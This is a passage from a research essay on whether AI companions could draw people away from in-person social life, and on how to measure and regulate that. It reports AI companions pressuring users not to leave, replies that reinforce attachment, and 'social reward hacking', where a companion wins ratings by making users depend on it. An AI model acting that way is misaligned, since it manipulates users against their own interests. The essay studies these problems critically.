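People who never use the companion can also lose out. Suppose only a fifth of the town uses it, but it makes staying in worth 0.25 more to them. The share of the town going out again falls to 70%, with drops to 50% among users and 75% among nonusers. A trial that gave companions to a few hundred people scattered across a country would miss this loss, because most of their friends would still be going out.

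The fall is gradual when $s$ is below 1, because each person who stays in leads fewer than one other to follow. When $s$ is above 1, the number of people going out can collapse. Suppose $s=1.5$ and $b=-0.4$, so that going out is unpleasant alone but excellent in a crowd. If everyone is going out, raising the value of staying in by up to 0.1 changes nothing. Raising it by 0.11 makes 1% of people stay in, then 2.5%, then nearly 5%, and so on until nobody goes out. Removing the companion would not bring them back, because nobody wants to be the first to go out.

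A collapse is also possible with a lower $s$ if many people value staying in about equally, since a small change could then lead them all to stay in at once. A whole country is unlikely to collapse this way, because people go out for many reasons that don't depend on how many others do. Small groups are more fragile. Suppose twelve friends play five-a-side football, which needs ten players. If each turns up 90% of the time, they can play in 89% of weeks. If each turns up 80% of the time, they can play in only 56%, and some may decide the game is no longer worth keeping an evening free for.

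All these numbers are invented, and no one has measured $s$ for social life. It could be negative in places such as gyms and parks, which many people prefer when they are quiet. But there is evidence that it is often above zero. Using two data sets with more than half a million respondents, Young and Lim (2014), in *Time as a Network Good*, found that unemployed people's mood improves at weekends about as much as workers' does. Both groups spend much more time with others at weekends. The unemployed benefit comparatively little from their free weekdays, when most other people are at work.

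That result also suggests that leaving work is less attractive when friends are busy all day, which would limit withdrawal. An AI companion might weaken this effect because it is available during working hours.

Commuting is the closest real case of the model. In *Remote Work and City Structure* (Monte, Porcher and Rossi-Hansberg, 2025), the value of working in a city center depends on how many others work there. The researchers tracked trips to US city centers using mobile phone data up to mid-2022. In the largest cities, trips fell by about 80% during the pandemic and then settled at 60% of their pre-pandemic level. Trips in the smallest cities fell by a similar amount but recovered completely.

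Monte and colleagues argue that the difference arises because many large cities have two stable outcomes, a busy center or a quiet one, and the pandemic pushed them from the first to the second. Two outcomes are more likely where workers gain a lot from being near each other and can also work well from home. They estimate that the cities stuck with fewer commuters are 2.3% worse off on average. Workers in large cities might also have discovered during lockdown that they liked avoiding a long commute, which could explain the difference without any spillover. The researchers' model allows for differences in commuting costs, but the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

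Slow change should not be too reassuring, because a technology that makes staying in easier can have little effect for years and then a large one after a shock that moves many people at once. Remote work followed this pattern. The same researchers estimate that four decades of better communication technology had raised the share of Americans working remotely to only 2.6% by 2019. The share reached 15% in 2021 and was still 11% in 2023.

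Companions might also change how well people get on when they do meet. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that as people form more of their relationships with AI, other humans will influence them less. An agreeable companion could then reinforce each user's odd habits and beliefs until people have less in common. But the paper also considers whether similar companions would make their users more alike. There is no direct evidence yet for either effect.

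### Would users rather everyone quit?

In the Facebook deactivation study, participants left while most of their friends stayed. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) examines what people would want if everyone left together. The researchers ran an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students, summarized in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They asked each student how much money he or she would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and how much he or she would pay to have all participating students at the university, themselves included, give it up. The answers could lead to real offers, so students had a reason to be honest.

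| Average value over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users need if the others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| What users and nonusers together would pay for everyone to quit | $43 | $9 |

The average user would demand $55 to quit TikTok on their own but would pay $24 for everyone to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, where people feel pressure to use something they wish did not exist. They asked users who wanted everyone to quit why they stayed. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok. Nonusers wanted the platforms gone even more, which suggests that other people's use makes them worse off.

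Users were more divided than the averages suggest. Only 46% of Instagram users would pay anything for everyone to quit. For TikTok, 60% would, but when asked directly, only 33% of its users said they would prefer a world without the app. The dollar figures may not apply elsewhere, because the participants were college students, and much of their social life runs through these apps. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can use a product heavily without being glad it exists.

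The trap would work differently for AI companions. Users stay on Instagram partly because their friends are there, but quitting a companion wouldn't cut them off from their friends, so they could quit without waiting for anyone else. But they would also have less reason to quit when others did. TikTok was worth $16 less to its users if other students might leave too, so some users leaving could encourage others to follow. A private companion is just as good when nobody else has one, and may seem even more valuable if friends have stopped going out. Multiplayer AI-generated worlds would probably be more like TikTok.

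### Habit and weak self-control

Habit could amplify withdrawal by prolonging a temporary increase in use. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment, published in 2022, with about 2,000 American adults. An app on their phones measured their time on social media, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

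About a fifth of the reduction therefore lasted. If habits form in the same way when use rises, someone who spent an extra hour a day with a companion during a lonely month might still be spending an extra 12 or 13 minutes a day six weeks later. That would prolong the effect of a bad month, but use would not keep growing. The year-long Character.AI survey also found that use persisted with little sign of escalating.

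The experiment tested self-control separately by letting another randomly chosen group set optional daily time limits on their own apps. In this group, 89% used the limits, and use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People who could easily follow their own plans would have little need for the limits. Combining both results in a model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

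Problems with self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A product that exploits weak self-control would therefore take much more time from some users than from others.

The 31% estimate may not apply to AI companions. Participants joined through Facebook advertisements early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most of these apps. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. Reducing overuse also doesn't necessarily give people more company, since someone who puts down the phone may turn on the television. Paying people to cut their use improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better.

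Limited self-control could also strengthen the spillover. Like a time limit, a plan to meet a friend commits people in advance to something they might not feel like doing when the time comes. Someone whose friends have stopped making plans has to find the willpower to go out alone.

### Who would pay people not to work?

People can see less of their friends without losing any income, but most who stop working need someone to support them, and for many young men that is their family. Chicago Booth's *Video Killed the Radio Star*, an article on research into games and young men's work, reports that the share of young American men without jobs who lived with a parent or close relative rose from about 46% in 2000 to 67% in 2015. Few of them were receiving government aid.

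Family support may have let some of these men stay out of work longer. But the rise doesn't show that support drew them out of work, since men who lose a job often move home because they can't pay rent. Some parents can't afford to support an adult child, and those who can will eventually retire. Erik Hurst, one of the researchers, worried about these men reaching their thirties and forties with little work experience. Employers might not want them by then, so a withdrawal that began as a choice could become hard to reverse.

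Government payments could reach many more people. The best evidence on their effect comes from a trial that the nonprofit OpenResearch helped run, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). For three years, 1,000 randomly chosen low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while 2,000 others received $50. The larger payments increased household income by about 40%.

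Recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, a fall of roughly 5%. The share with a job fell by 3.9 percentage points, and recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* shows larger falls of 1.8 hours a week among younger recipients, some of whom may have gone back to school, and 2.8 hours among single parents.

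Recipients worked a little less and spent the extra time mostly on leisure, which they logged in diaries on a phone app. The diaries also recorded whom they were with, and Vivalt and colleagues found no clear change in time spent with any group. The closest to a significant result was less time with their bosses. So recipients didn't withdraw from friends and family, but they didn't see much more of them either.

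By contrast, Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), an advocacy group's review of more than 40 American pilots, concludes that cash strengthens employment. It reports large increases in full-time work in nearly 60% of programs. But the review mixes randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. In the OpenResearch trial, incomes rose over the three years in both groups, so a researcher who followed only the recipients might have concluded that the money helped them earn more. That trial was large and randomized, so it deserves more weight than the review on whether cash reduces work.

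The trial doesn't show what a permanent income would do. Few people can live on $1,000 a month, and recipients knew the payments would end. The effect on work grew during the trial and then seemed to shrink toward the end, when recipients were searching more for jobs. A larger payment for life could have a much bigger effect, especially if home entertainment also became much better.

### Where would freed time go?

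If AI reduced the demand for workers, many people would have more free time whether they wanted it or not. The Great Recession offers some guidance, because millions of Americans lost work over a short period. *Time Use during the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013) used time diaries to trace how people spent the lost work hours. About 50% of those hours went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, and 30% to housework and other unpaid work at home. Job hunting took between 2% and 6%. Socializing did not increase significantly.

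Someone who lost ten hours of work a week would spend about five more hours on leisure and three more on housework, and usually ten fewer around colleagues and customers. Large-scale job loss could therefore reduce in-person time even if AI entertainment never improved. If recreational computing is still a leisure luxury, companions and games would probably take up a larger share of the new free time than of existing free time.

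A recession may be a poor guide, though, since people who have just lost a job are often short of money and hope to return to work soon. Shorter working weeks would be different, because many people would have free time at once and would keep their jobs. *A gift of time* examines laws that reduced working hours in Japan and South Korea. In Japan, people spent the freed time on leisure and personal care. The Korean results were mixed, with some sign that people did more housework.

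The evidence so far conflicts on whether AI is giving people more free time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) describes a representative survey in which South Korean workers reported that generative AI had cut their working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. They spent most of the saved time on leisure during the working day. Whether this leisure gave them more company depends on whether they spent it chatting with colleagues or scrolling on their phones.

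American diaries suggest the opposite. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI. After ChatGPT appeared, people in the more exposed occupations worked about 3.75 hours a week longer than the comparison would predict. They cut back mostly on leisure away from screens, including socializing. The effect seems very large for a technology that many workers had barely started using when the diaries ended in 2023, and other changes after the pandemic may have contributed. But if the estimate is even partly right, AI could reduce time with friends by making people busier.

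Households that adopt ChatGPT seem to spend more time online. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tracked web browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. To separate ChatGPT's effect from other differences between households, they predicted adoption from each household's browsing before ChatGPT's release. They estimate that adoption increased leisure browsing by a factor of about 4.5 and left time on productive tasks unchanged.

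Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made chores and study more efficient, leaving more time for fun. But if productive browsing stayed the same and leisure browsing rose, total time on the computer must have risen too. The extra hours must have replaced time spent on something else, such as phones, television, sleep or other people, and the data cover none of these. The size of the estimate is also a reason for caution. Households that did a lot of schoolwork online in 2021 might have shifted toward leisure anyway once the pandemic eased.

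### What would hold people back?

The best-documented limits on withdrawal are that users get bored and quit, as the British trial of warm chatbots and the year-long Character.AI survey showed. A company can keep replacing the users who leave, but then different people would be heavy users at different times, which is less harmful than the same people withdrawing for years.

The need for income is a stronger limit on withdrawal, but it does more to keep people working than to keep them socializing. A remote worker can earn a full salary and see almost nobody. People with good jobs can also afford better entertainment at home, so rising incomes would not necessarily lead them to spend more time with others.

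Needs that AI can't easily meet also slow the spread of withdrawal. An AI companion can't hug anyone, and people who want children generally need to find a partner. Children then keep adults in company for years, which may be why Americans aged 35 to 44 spend more time with others than any other age group. But someone who wants children may never have them if they keep putting off dating because evenings at home are pleasant.

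Status is a less dependable check on withdrawal, because it depends on other people's opinions. A person in their twenties who neither works nor goes out may feel embarrassed and make more effort if most of their peers do both, but the embarrassment fades if many of them stay at home. Abraham and Kearney's suggestion about stigma among young men would fit this pattern. In the model of the town, fading stigma would raise $s$, so concern for status would discourage withdrawal less as it became more common.

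These wishes are probably strong enough to keep most people from withdrawing completely. They are less likely to prevent a small loss spread across many people. Someone can have a partner, a child and a job and still see friends one evening less each week. If half of all adults each lost three hours of company a week this way, average in-person time would fall by about 13 minutes a day.

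## Which measurements would detect harmful withdrawal early?

A company could get the clearest early warning by withholding an engagement feature from a random group of users for a year and comparing how much time that group and other users spend with people. No companion company appears to have published such a comparison. Existing measures are weaker. Usage logs and tests of chatbots' replies don't show what happens to users' friendships, and questionnaires detect loneliness better than withdrawal. No national survey seems to record how long people spend with AI. Even a reliable measure of withdrawal wouldn't settle whether it was harmful, since some people may prefer to see less of others.

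### Is it harm if people choose it?

Suppose a man used to see his friends three evenings a week and now sees them once, because he prefers talking to an AI companion. On one view, his choice shows that the change isn't harming him. He has tried both and knows better than any researcher which he likes more. Economists usually judge whether people are better off by what they choose, and people who worry about how others spend their leisure have often just disliked the activity.

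One reply is that he may regret the choice. If he opens the app most nights meaning to stay ten minutes and stays two hours, his behavior is a poor guide to what he wants. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for about a third of social media use, which suggests that this is common. This reply still leaves the judgment to him, but it relies on what he would choose in advance. Whether he sets a time limit when offered one is better evidence of that choice than whether he says he should cut down.

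His friends have also lost two evenings a week with him, without any say in it. That alone seems a weak reason to complain, because nobody owes their friends three evenings a week and people see less of each other for many ordinary reasons. The complaint is stronger if he has children, or if so many people stay in that going out gets worse for everyone.

He may also have had few alternatives. If his friends had moved away, his choice would show only that he prefers the companion to an evening alone. Taking it away would then make him worse off, and the better remedy would be to give him someone to see.

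A life can also go badly even if the person living it is content. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in, which would mean that we care about actually doing things and knowing people, as well as about how life feels. If he was right, a happy user of an AI companion could be missing something that no well-being survey would detect.

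Later experiments made the refusal harder to interpret. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they had been living in the machine and could now leave. About half chose to stay, and most did if their real life was in a prison. Dan Weijers (2014) found that most students refused the machine for themselves but were split roughly evenly when choosing for a stranger who had already spent half his life in it. If people refused mainly because they valued reality, those already inside should have wanted to leave. Status quo bias, a preference for whatever life one already has, therefore seems to explain part of the refusal.

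Because of that bias, people who find AI friends repellent may just prefer the life they know, and so may users who say they would never quit. The fairest judges are probably people who have recently lived both ways, such as users who have just spent a month without their companion. We would learn more by asking them whether they want it back than by asking committed users or people who have never tried one.

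If users spend less time with other people, that is a reason to investigate. The case for calling the change harmful is much stronger if they want to cut back their use and can't, or would choose human company if they could get it.

### What can a company see?

Companies already know how often, at what hour and for how long people use a companion, but time spent may not be the best measure. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and their use had grown more. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups. However, only five of the 74 used chatbots for reasons related to companionship, so session length could still matter for companions.

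Why people use AI may matter more than how much they use it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 American adults about their motives for using AI and, a year later, about whether they had trouble controlling their use. Those who had used AI for company reported more trouble. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of that link, while frequency of use, tested separately, accounted for 22%. The 77% is probably too high because the two measures overlap: the scale for problematic use also includes turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety.

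A company trying to detect whether its AI companion is displacing social contact should track whether evening and weekend use is growing, since a chat at 7 p.m. on a Saturday might replace time with a friend. Late-night use is easy to log, but it is more informative about sleep than about social contact because a chat at 2 a.m. rarely replaces time with a friend.

A company could also ask users whether they see people less because of the companion. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* uses such a scale to measure "self-attributed offline social displacement." But people can't easily tell what they would have done otherwise. In the deactivation study by Zhao and colleagues, many participants who gave up AI noticed little change in their social lives, even though their group as a whole met more people. The company would learn more by regularly asking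 users how many people they spent time with the day before, and using a controlled comparison to determine whether the companion caused any change.

Other tests examine the chatbot. Checking how a companion responds when users say goodbye can reveal whether it pressures them to stay. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) test a wider range of behavior, using 368 prompts designed to bring out 31 companionship behaviors. They grade each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all the models they tested, which included o3-mini and Claude 4.

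The original test used one judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) describes a later version with three judges, who rate each reply on ten behaviors, including whether it isolates the user from others or tries to prolong the conversation. The three judges each gave a different rating in only about 1.6% of cases. These tests are cheap enough to run before every release. However, a warm reply is sometimes appropriate, and the tests can't show whether one led anyone to stay home.

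### How many users rely on a chatbot emotionally?

OpenAI is unusual in having published a rate of possible emotional attachment among its users. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer rate. A later OpenAI update describes a way to recognize risks that become clear only over time, but so far it covers self-harm and harm to others. The same approach might suit emotional reliance, which also tends to build up gradually.

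Rare problems are hard to count because even a low rate of false positives can distort the total. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are reliant, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 120 people correctly and about 100 by mistake. A slightly stricter detector could cut the reported rate by a third even if users hadn't changed. OpenAI acknowledges the problem of false positives and warns that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

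A correct flag is also weak evidence of what caused the withdrawal. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which examines dependence in companion chats, was sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". A detector should probably flag that message, but the participant may have had nobody to talk to before using the AI.

### What do the questionnaires measure?

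Researchers can choose from several established scales and a growing number of new ones.

| Scale | Sample item | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA loneliness scale | "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" | Loneliness can fall while withdrawal grows |
| Lubben social network scale | How many friends do you see or hear from at least once a month? | Misses a drop from weekly to monthly contact |
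| HQ-25 hikikomori questionnaire | "It is hard for me to join in on groups" | Many false alarms |
| AI chatbot dependence scale | "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable" | Says nothing about other people |

AI companions create a new problem for the UCLA scale, because someone who talks to one every night may truthfully answer that they never lack companionship. The Lubben scale avoids this problem by counting relatives and friends. *Living with AI Companions* includes a chatbot version of one Lubben question, which asked how many chatbots people felt at ease talking to about private matters. Asking both versions over time would show whether people have fewer human confidants as they gain artificial ones.

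The HQ-25 comes closest to measuring withdrawal itself. People rate 25 statements about the past six months from 0 to 4, and a total of 42 or more suggests a risk of hikikomori. According to *Psychometric Properties of the Italian Version of the 25-Item Hikikomori Questionnaire*, the statements cover difficulty in socializing, physical isolation and lack of emotional support. But *Hikikomori in the Middle East* reports that scores correlate at 0.88 with the UCLA loneliness scale, so the two questionnaires rank people in much the same order.

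It would also be a poor way to screen a whole population. *Social Withdrawal (Hikikomori) Conditions in China* reports that in the developers' clinical study, the cutoff identified 94% of people with hikikomori but cleared only 61% of those without it. Among 1,000 people of whom 20 had hikikomori, roughly the Japanese rate, it would flag 19 of the 20 and 382 of the 980 without it, so only about one in 20 people flagged would have the condition. The Chinese version cleared 91% of people without it, but even then only about one in six people flagged would have it. The average score could still be useful for comparing two large groups.

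Scales of problematic chatbot use are less settled. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) counts at least seven, most with little research behind them. Several adapt criteria for smartphone or social media addiction, so they may detect addiction partly because their designers assumed chatbot use would resemble it. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, lists eight studies that didn't define the problem they were measuring.

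The results vary accordingly. Vasiliu cites surveys that classed 24% of Chinese adolescents as dependent on AI and 33% of a group of Zimbabwean students as addicted. In the American study by Suh and colleagues, only 6% scored above the midpoint of the scale. The young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing dependence scales. They described turning to a chatbot first for everything and feeling their own abilities fade, experiences those scales barely cover.

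The most useful survey questions for detecting regret are about control. Hwang and colleagues asked companion users whether they spent more time with their companion than they had intended. Answering yes while also seeing fewer people than before would be more worrying than either sign alone.

### Why is time alone a poor alarm?

National time diaries can show that people are spending less time with others, but total time alone doesn't distinguish withdrawal from remote work or online games with friends. The recent figures also haven't changed in step with the spread of chatbots. The share of Americans who socialized on an average day had already fallen to 30% in 2024, according to Marketplace's *Latest time use survey shows Americans are spending more time at home* (2025), and it was still 30% in 2025.

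Averages are also too noisy to give an early warning. Suppose the time people spend with others has a standard deviation of 4.5 hours across diaries. With about 6,100 diaries a year, the difference between two years' averages would have a margin of error of nearly ±10 minutes. If 2% of Americans stopped seeing anyone, the average would fall by nine minutes, which could easily be due to chance.

The share of people who saw nobody all day would detect the same change sooner. If that share started at 10%, it would rise to 11.8%, and this 1.8-point increase is larger than the margin of error of about 1.1 points. Statistics agencies could publish this figure from diaries they already collect. It would miss a small loss of contact spread across many people. To detect that, agencies would need larger samples or several years of data.

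### Does any national survey record time with AI?

The American Time Use Survey doesn't yet include questions about AI. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) invited comments on a plan to add some. In its notice, quoted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026), the bureau acknowledges that no federal survey links people's AI use to a detailed record of their day. The bureau would ask the questions for two years from January 2027, but it still needed White House budget office approval when FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) appeared. On the survey's usual schedule, the first results would arrive in mid-2028.

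The plan covers whether people use AI, for which tasks, and how that relates to their time at work, in education, on housework and at leisure, but it doesn't mention companionship. The diaries already record who else was present, so one added question about using AI for company would let researchers compare companion users' in-person time with everyone else's. This comparison wouldn't show whether companions had caused any difference.

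Other official surveys measure different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) covers AI use at work and the hours it saved. In 2025 Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, first asked people whether they had used AI tools to create content such as text or images in the past three months, according to Our World in Data. Someone who chats with a companion every night might reasonably answer no to that question. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports how often people use chatbots, including the 4% of adults who use them almost constantly, but not how many hours they spend on them.

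Some countries also run diary surveys too rarely to give an early warning. France has just collected a new round, but it runs the survey only about every ten years, according to INSEE's *Time Use Survey 2025-2026* (2026). Online diaries are faster and cheaper and could include screen time, according to ESCoE's *Tracking time in a digital world*, which describes work on the next British surveys.

### How would a holdout work?

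Unlike these measures, a holdout can separate the effect of a companion from the reasons people start using one. The company withholds a change from a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with users who receive it. The change might be a longer memory, messages that the companion sends first, or a model trained on engagement. If the two groups later differ by more than chance in how much time they spend with people, the change caused the difference.

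Companies already run such comparisons, but Meta's tests of its companions lasted a week and measured use. To detect withdrawal, a company would need to keep each group on its assigned version for perhaps a year and ask users how much contact they have with other people. It would also have to survey people who had quit the app. Otherwise, if the more engaging version retained more of its lonely users, it would seem to have made people lonelier even if it hadn't.

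The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 175 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 |

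The last row matters if harm is concentrated in a minority of users. A feature that reduced time with other people by 0.3 SD for a tenth of users and left everyone else unaffected would lower the average by only 0.03 SD.

University researchers can seldom recruit even the sample in the second row. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD and had to screen 7,900 people to find 625 participants. At that trial's rate of $40 a week, paying 1,570 people to give up AI for a year would cost about $3.3 million. An app with 2.5 million users, De Freitas's figure for Replika, could withhold a new feature from a holdout group of 1%, or 25,000 people, at little cost. If only a tenth of them answered a survey, the group would still have 2,500 respondents.

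Even a loss of 0.1 SD can be large, since it equals 27 minutes a day with the SD of 4.5 hours assumed above. Detecting a 10-minute loss with one diary day per person would take about 11,400 people per group, but fewer if each person reported on several days.

A holdout measures the effect of one change, not the effect of having a companion at all. It also doesn't measure what users' friends lose, unless the company withholds the change from whole towns or campuses and surveys nonusers there too.

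### Can companies game the measures?

A measure becomes less reliable once a company has a reason to improve it. If a regulator capped session length, a companion could end each chat on time and message the user ten minutes later. If the regulator tracked the share of users who reported seeing people less, the company could survey only its happiest users.

Tests of a model's replies are especially easy to train for. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows the model's score on difficult conversations about emotional reliance rising from 0.507 to 0.976 between the August and October 2025 versions. This may well be a real improvement, and OpenAI estimates that undesired replies in such conversations also fell by about 80% in actual use. But both figures measure only what ChatGPT writes, and a companion could tell users to call a friend in every conversation and still be so pleasant that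 they never do.

Outsiders could make it harder for companies to manipulate the results by keeping some test prompts secret and fixing definitions in advance. The best protection is for someone outside the company to measure something it can't easily control, for example by asking users how many people they saw in person the day before.

Voluntary publication also perversely favors companies that never look for reliance, because they have no rates to attract bad press. After OpenAI released its rates, Platformer calculated how many people they represented and called the totals disturbingly large.

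Outside researchers mostly depend on companies to share data voluntarily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before it worked with MIT on a survey of more than 4,000 people and a month-long trial. The partnership also let researchers study real conversations. MIT Media Lab reports that emotional engagement was rare in these conversations and concentrated in a small group of users. Without a company partner, researchers have to ask users to donate their records, as Zhao and colleagues did, and the people who agree may not be typical users.

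Researchers don't need full access to conversations to study withdrawal, and such access would put very private material at risk. The company could invite a random sample of users to an independent survey and, with their consent, tell the researchers only which version each person had and how much they used it. The researchers would ask about friends, work and regrets, and the company would never see the answers.

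## Which design rules and laws could prevent it?

Nobody has yet shown that a design rule leads users of AI companions to spend more time with other people. The most promising rule would stop companies from training companions to increase use, since tests at Chai and Meta show that such training does increase it. Reminders have barely changed behavior in similar products, and time limits have had mixed results. Companion laws in the United States mostly deal with self-harm or children. China goes further by forbidding companies to make replacing social contact a goal for users of any age, but its regulators may find violations hard to prove.

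### Training for something other than use

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI rejected time spent as a goal. It wrote that it cares more about whether people do what they came to do, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. The company still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it considers return visits evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

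A company may lose few users by giving up long sessions, since Chai's reward model for prolonging chats improved retention less than its other two reward models. But a company that optimizes for return visits could still cause withdrawal without making any session longer, because someone who returns for a short chat every evening may skip evenings with friends.

Replacing engagement with another goal can also go wrong. In 2018 Facebook began to favor posts likely to start conversations over posts people would watch passively. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook's own researchers had found the change rewarded angry posts. A companion trained to have "meaningful" conversations might similarly learn to stir up drama.

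Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the trial of warm and cold chatbots, proposes a more ambitious goal with other co-authors in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). Alignment usually means getting an AI to do what people want, but they argue that this isn't enough for a companion, because months of conversation can change what its user wants. The companion could then earn good ratings by making the user depend on it for comfort, which they call social reward hacking. They start from a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and close ties with others. A socioaffectively aligned companion would support those needs over time, even when its user would prefer flattery at that moment.

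I find the diagnosis convincing, but the goal is hard to train for. The company has to decide when a user's long-term needs outweigh what they want now, and evidence about long-term needs arrives slowly. It could start by asking a sample of users, a month later, whether they were glad of the time they had spent with their companion, and training on those answers, though people who had become attached to their companion might say yes regardless.

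### Letting people leave

China has the most direct rule on goodbyes. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation, according to the full translation in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), published by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. The "one more thing" hook that worked best in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment would probably break this rule, at least if a plain "good night" counts as asking to leave.

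A rule against manipulative replies to users' goodbyes would have a small direct benefit, since these replies probably add only seconds to the average conversation. But users lose nothing under the rule, and regulators can easily check compliance by having simulated users say goodbye a few hundred times.

Messages that bring people back may matter more, because they can start sessions that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Under California's newest companion law, push notifications for minors will be off unless a parent turns them on. Companies could easily test the effect on adults by turning notifications off for a random group and asking users whom they saw that week.

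### Do reminders work?

ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since August 2025. In the pop-up shown in its announcement, OpenAI asks users whether it is a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI did not say how many people stop chatting when they see the reminder.

Online gambling offers some evidence on how well reminders work. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. When it only asked whether the player wanted to continue, fewer than 1% of sessions ended at once. When it added that few people play for so long and that a break often helps, about 1.4% did. Companion users may respond more, because people who have just played 1,000 games are unusually determined, but a reminder would have to work many times better to make much difference.

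New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation, no more than once a day, and another every three hours, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Many users would never see the three-hour notice, since the average Character.AI user in the year-long survey reported less than an hour of use a day.

New York's notice that users aren't talking to a human could hurt some of them. In a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that users generally know this already and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that reminders could deepen the distress of users who are isolated or suicidal. They draw on related research and did not test reminders in a trial,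 so the size of the risk is unknown. A notice at the start still seems worthwhile to prevent deception, but repeating it during a painful conversation is harder to justify.

### Time limits

From July 2027, California will limit minors by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent with a linked account can change these limits, according to the text of *SB 1119* (2026) on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation. Young Americans who use AI typically spend about an hour a day on it, so the daily limit would affect only the heaviest users, who are probably the right ones to target.

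The limit applies separately to each company, so a teenager who has used up two hours on one company's app can open another's. The same law requires a companion's memory of past conversations to be off by default, which may weaken attachment but also means that the teenager loses less by switching apps.

Time limits that users can dismiss do very little. In 2023 TikTok introduced a default 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, who could continue by entering a passcode. NPR reported in 2024, citing documents from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, that in the company's own tests use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. California's limit should do better because children can't dismiss it, although they can get around it by borrowing an adult's account.

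In November 2019, China began limiting minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined logs of more than 7 billion hours of play and found no drop in heavy play. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase this small would not matter.

But the study's data did not show players' ages. If minors had made up a tenth of heavy players and half of them had obeyed the rule, heavy play would have fallen by only 5%, and growth among adults could have hidden that. The logs also came from only one segment of the industry. So the study is good evidence that the limits didn't reduce heavy play overall, but weaker evidence about how children responded.

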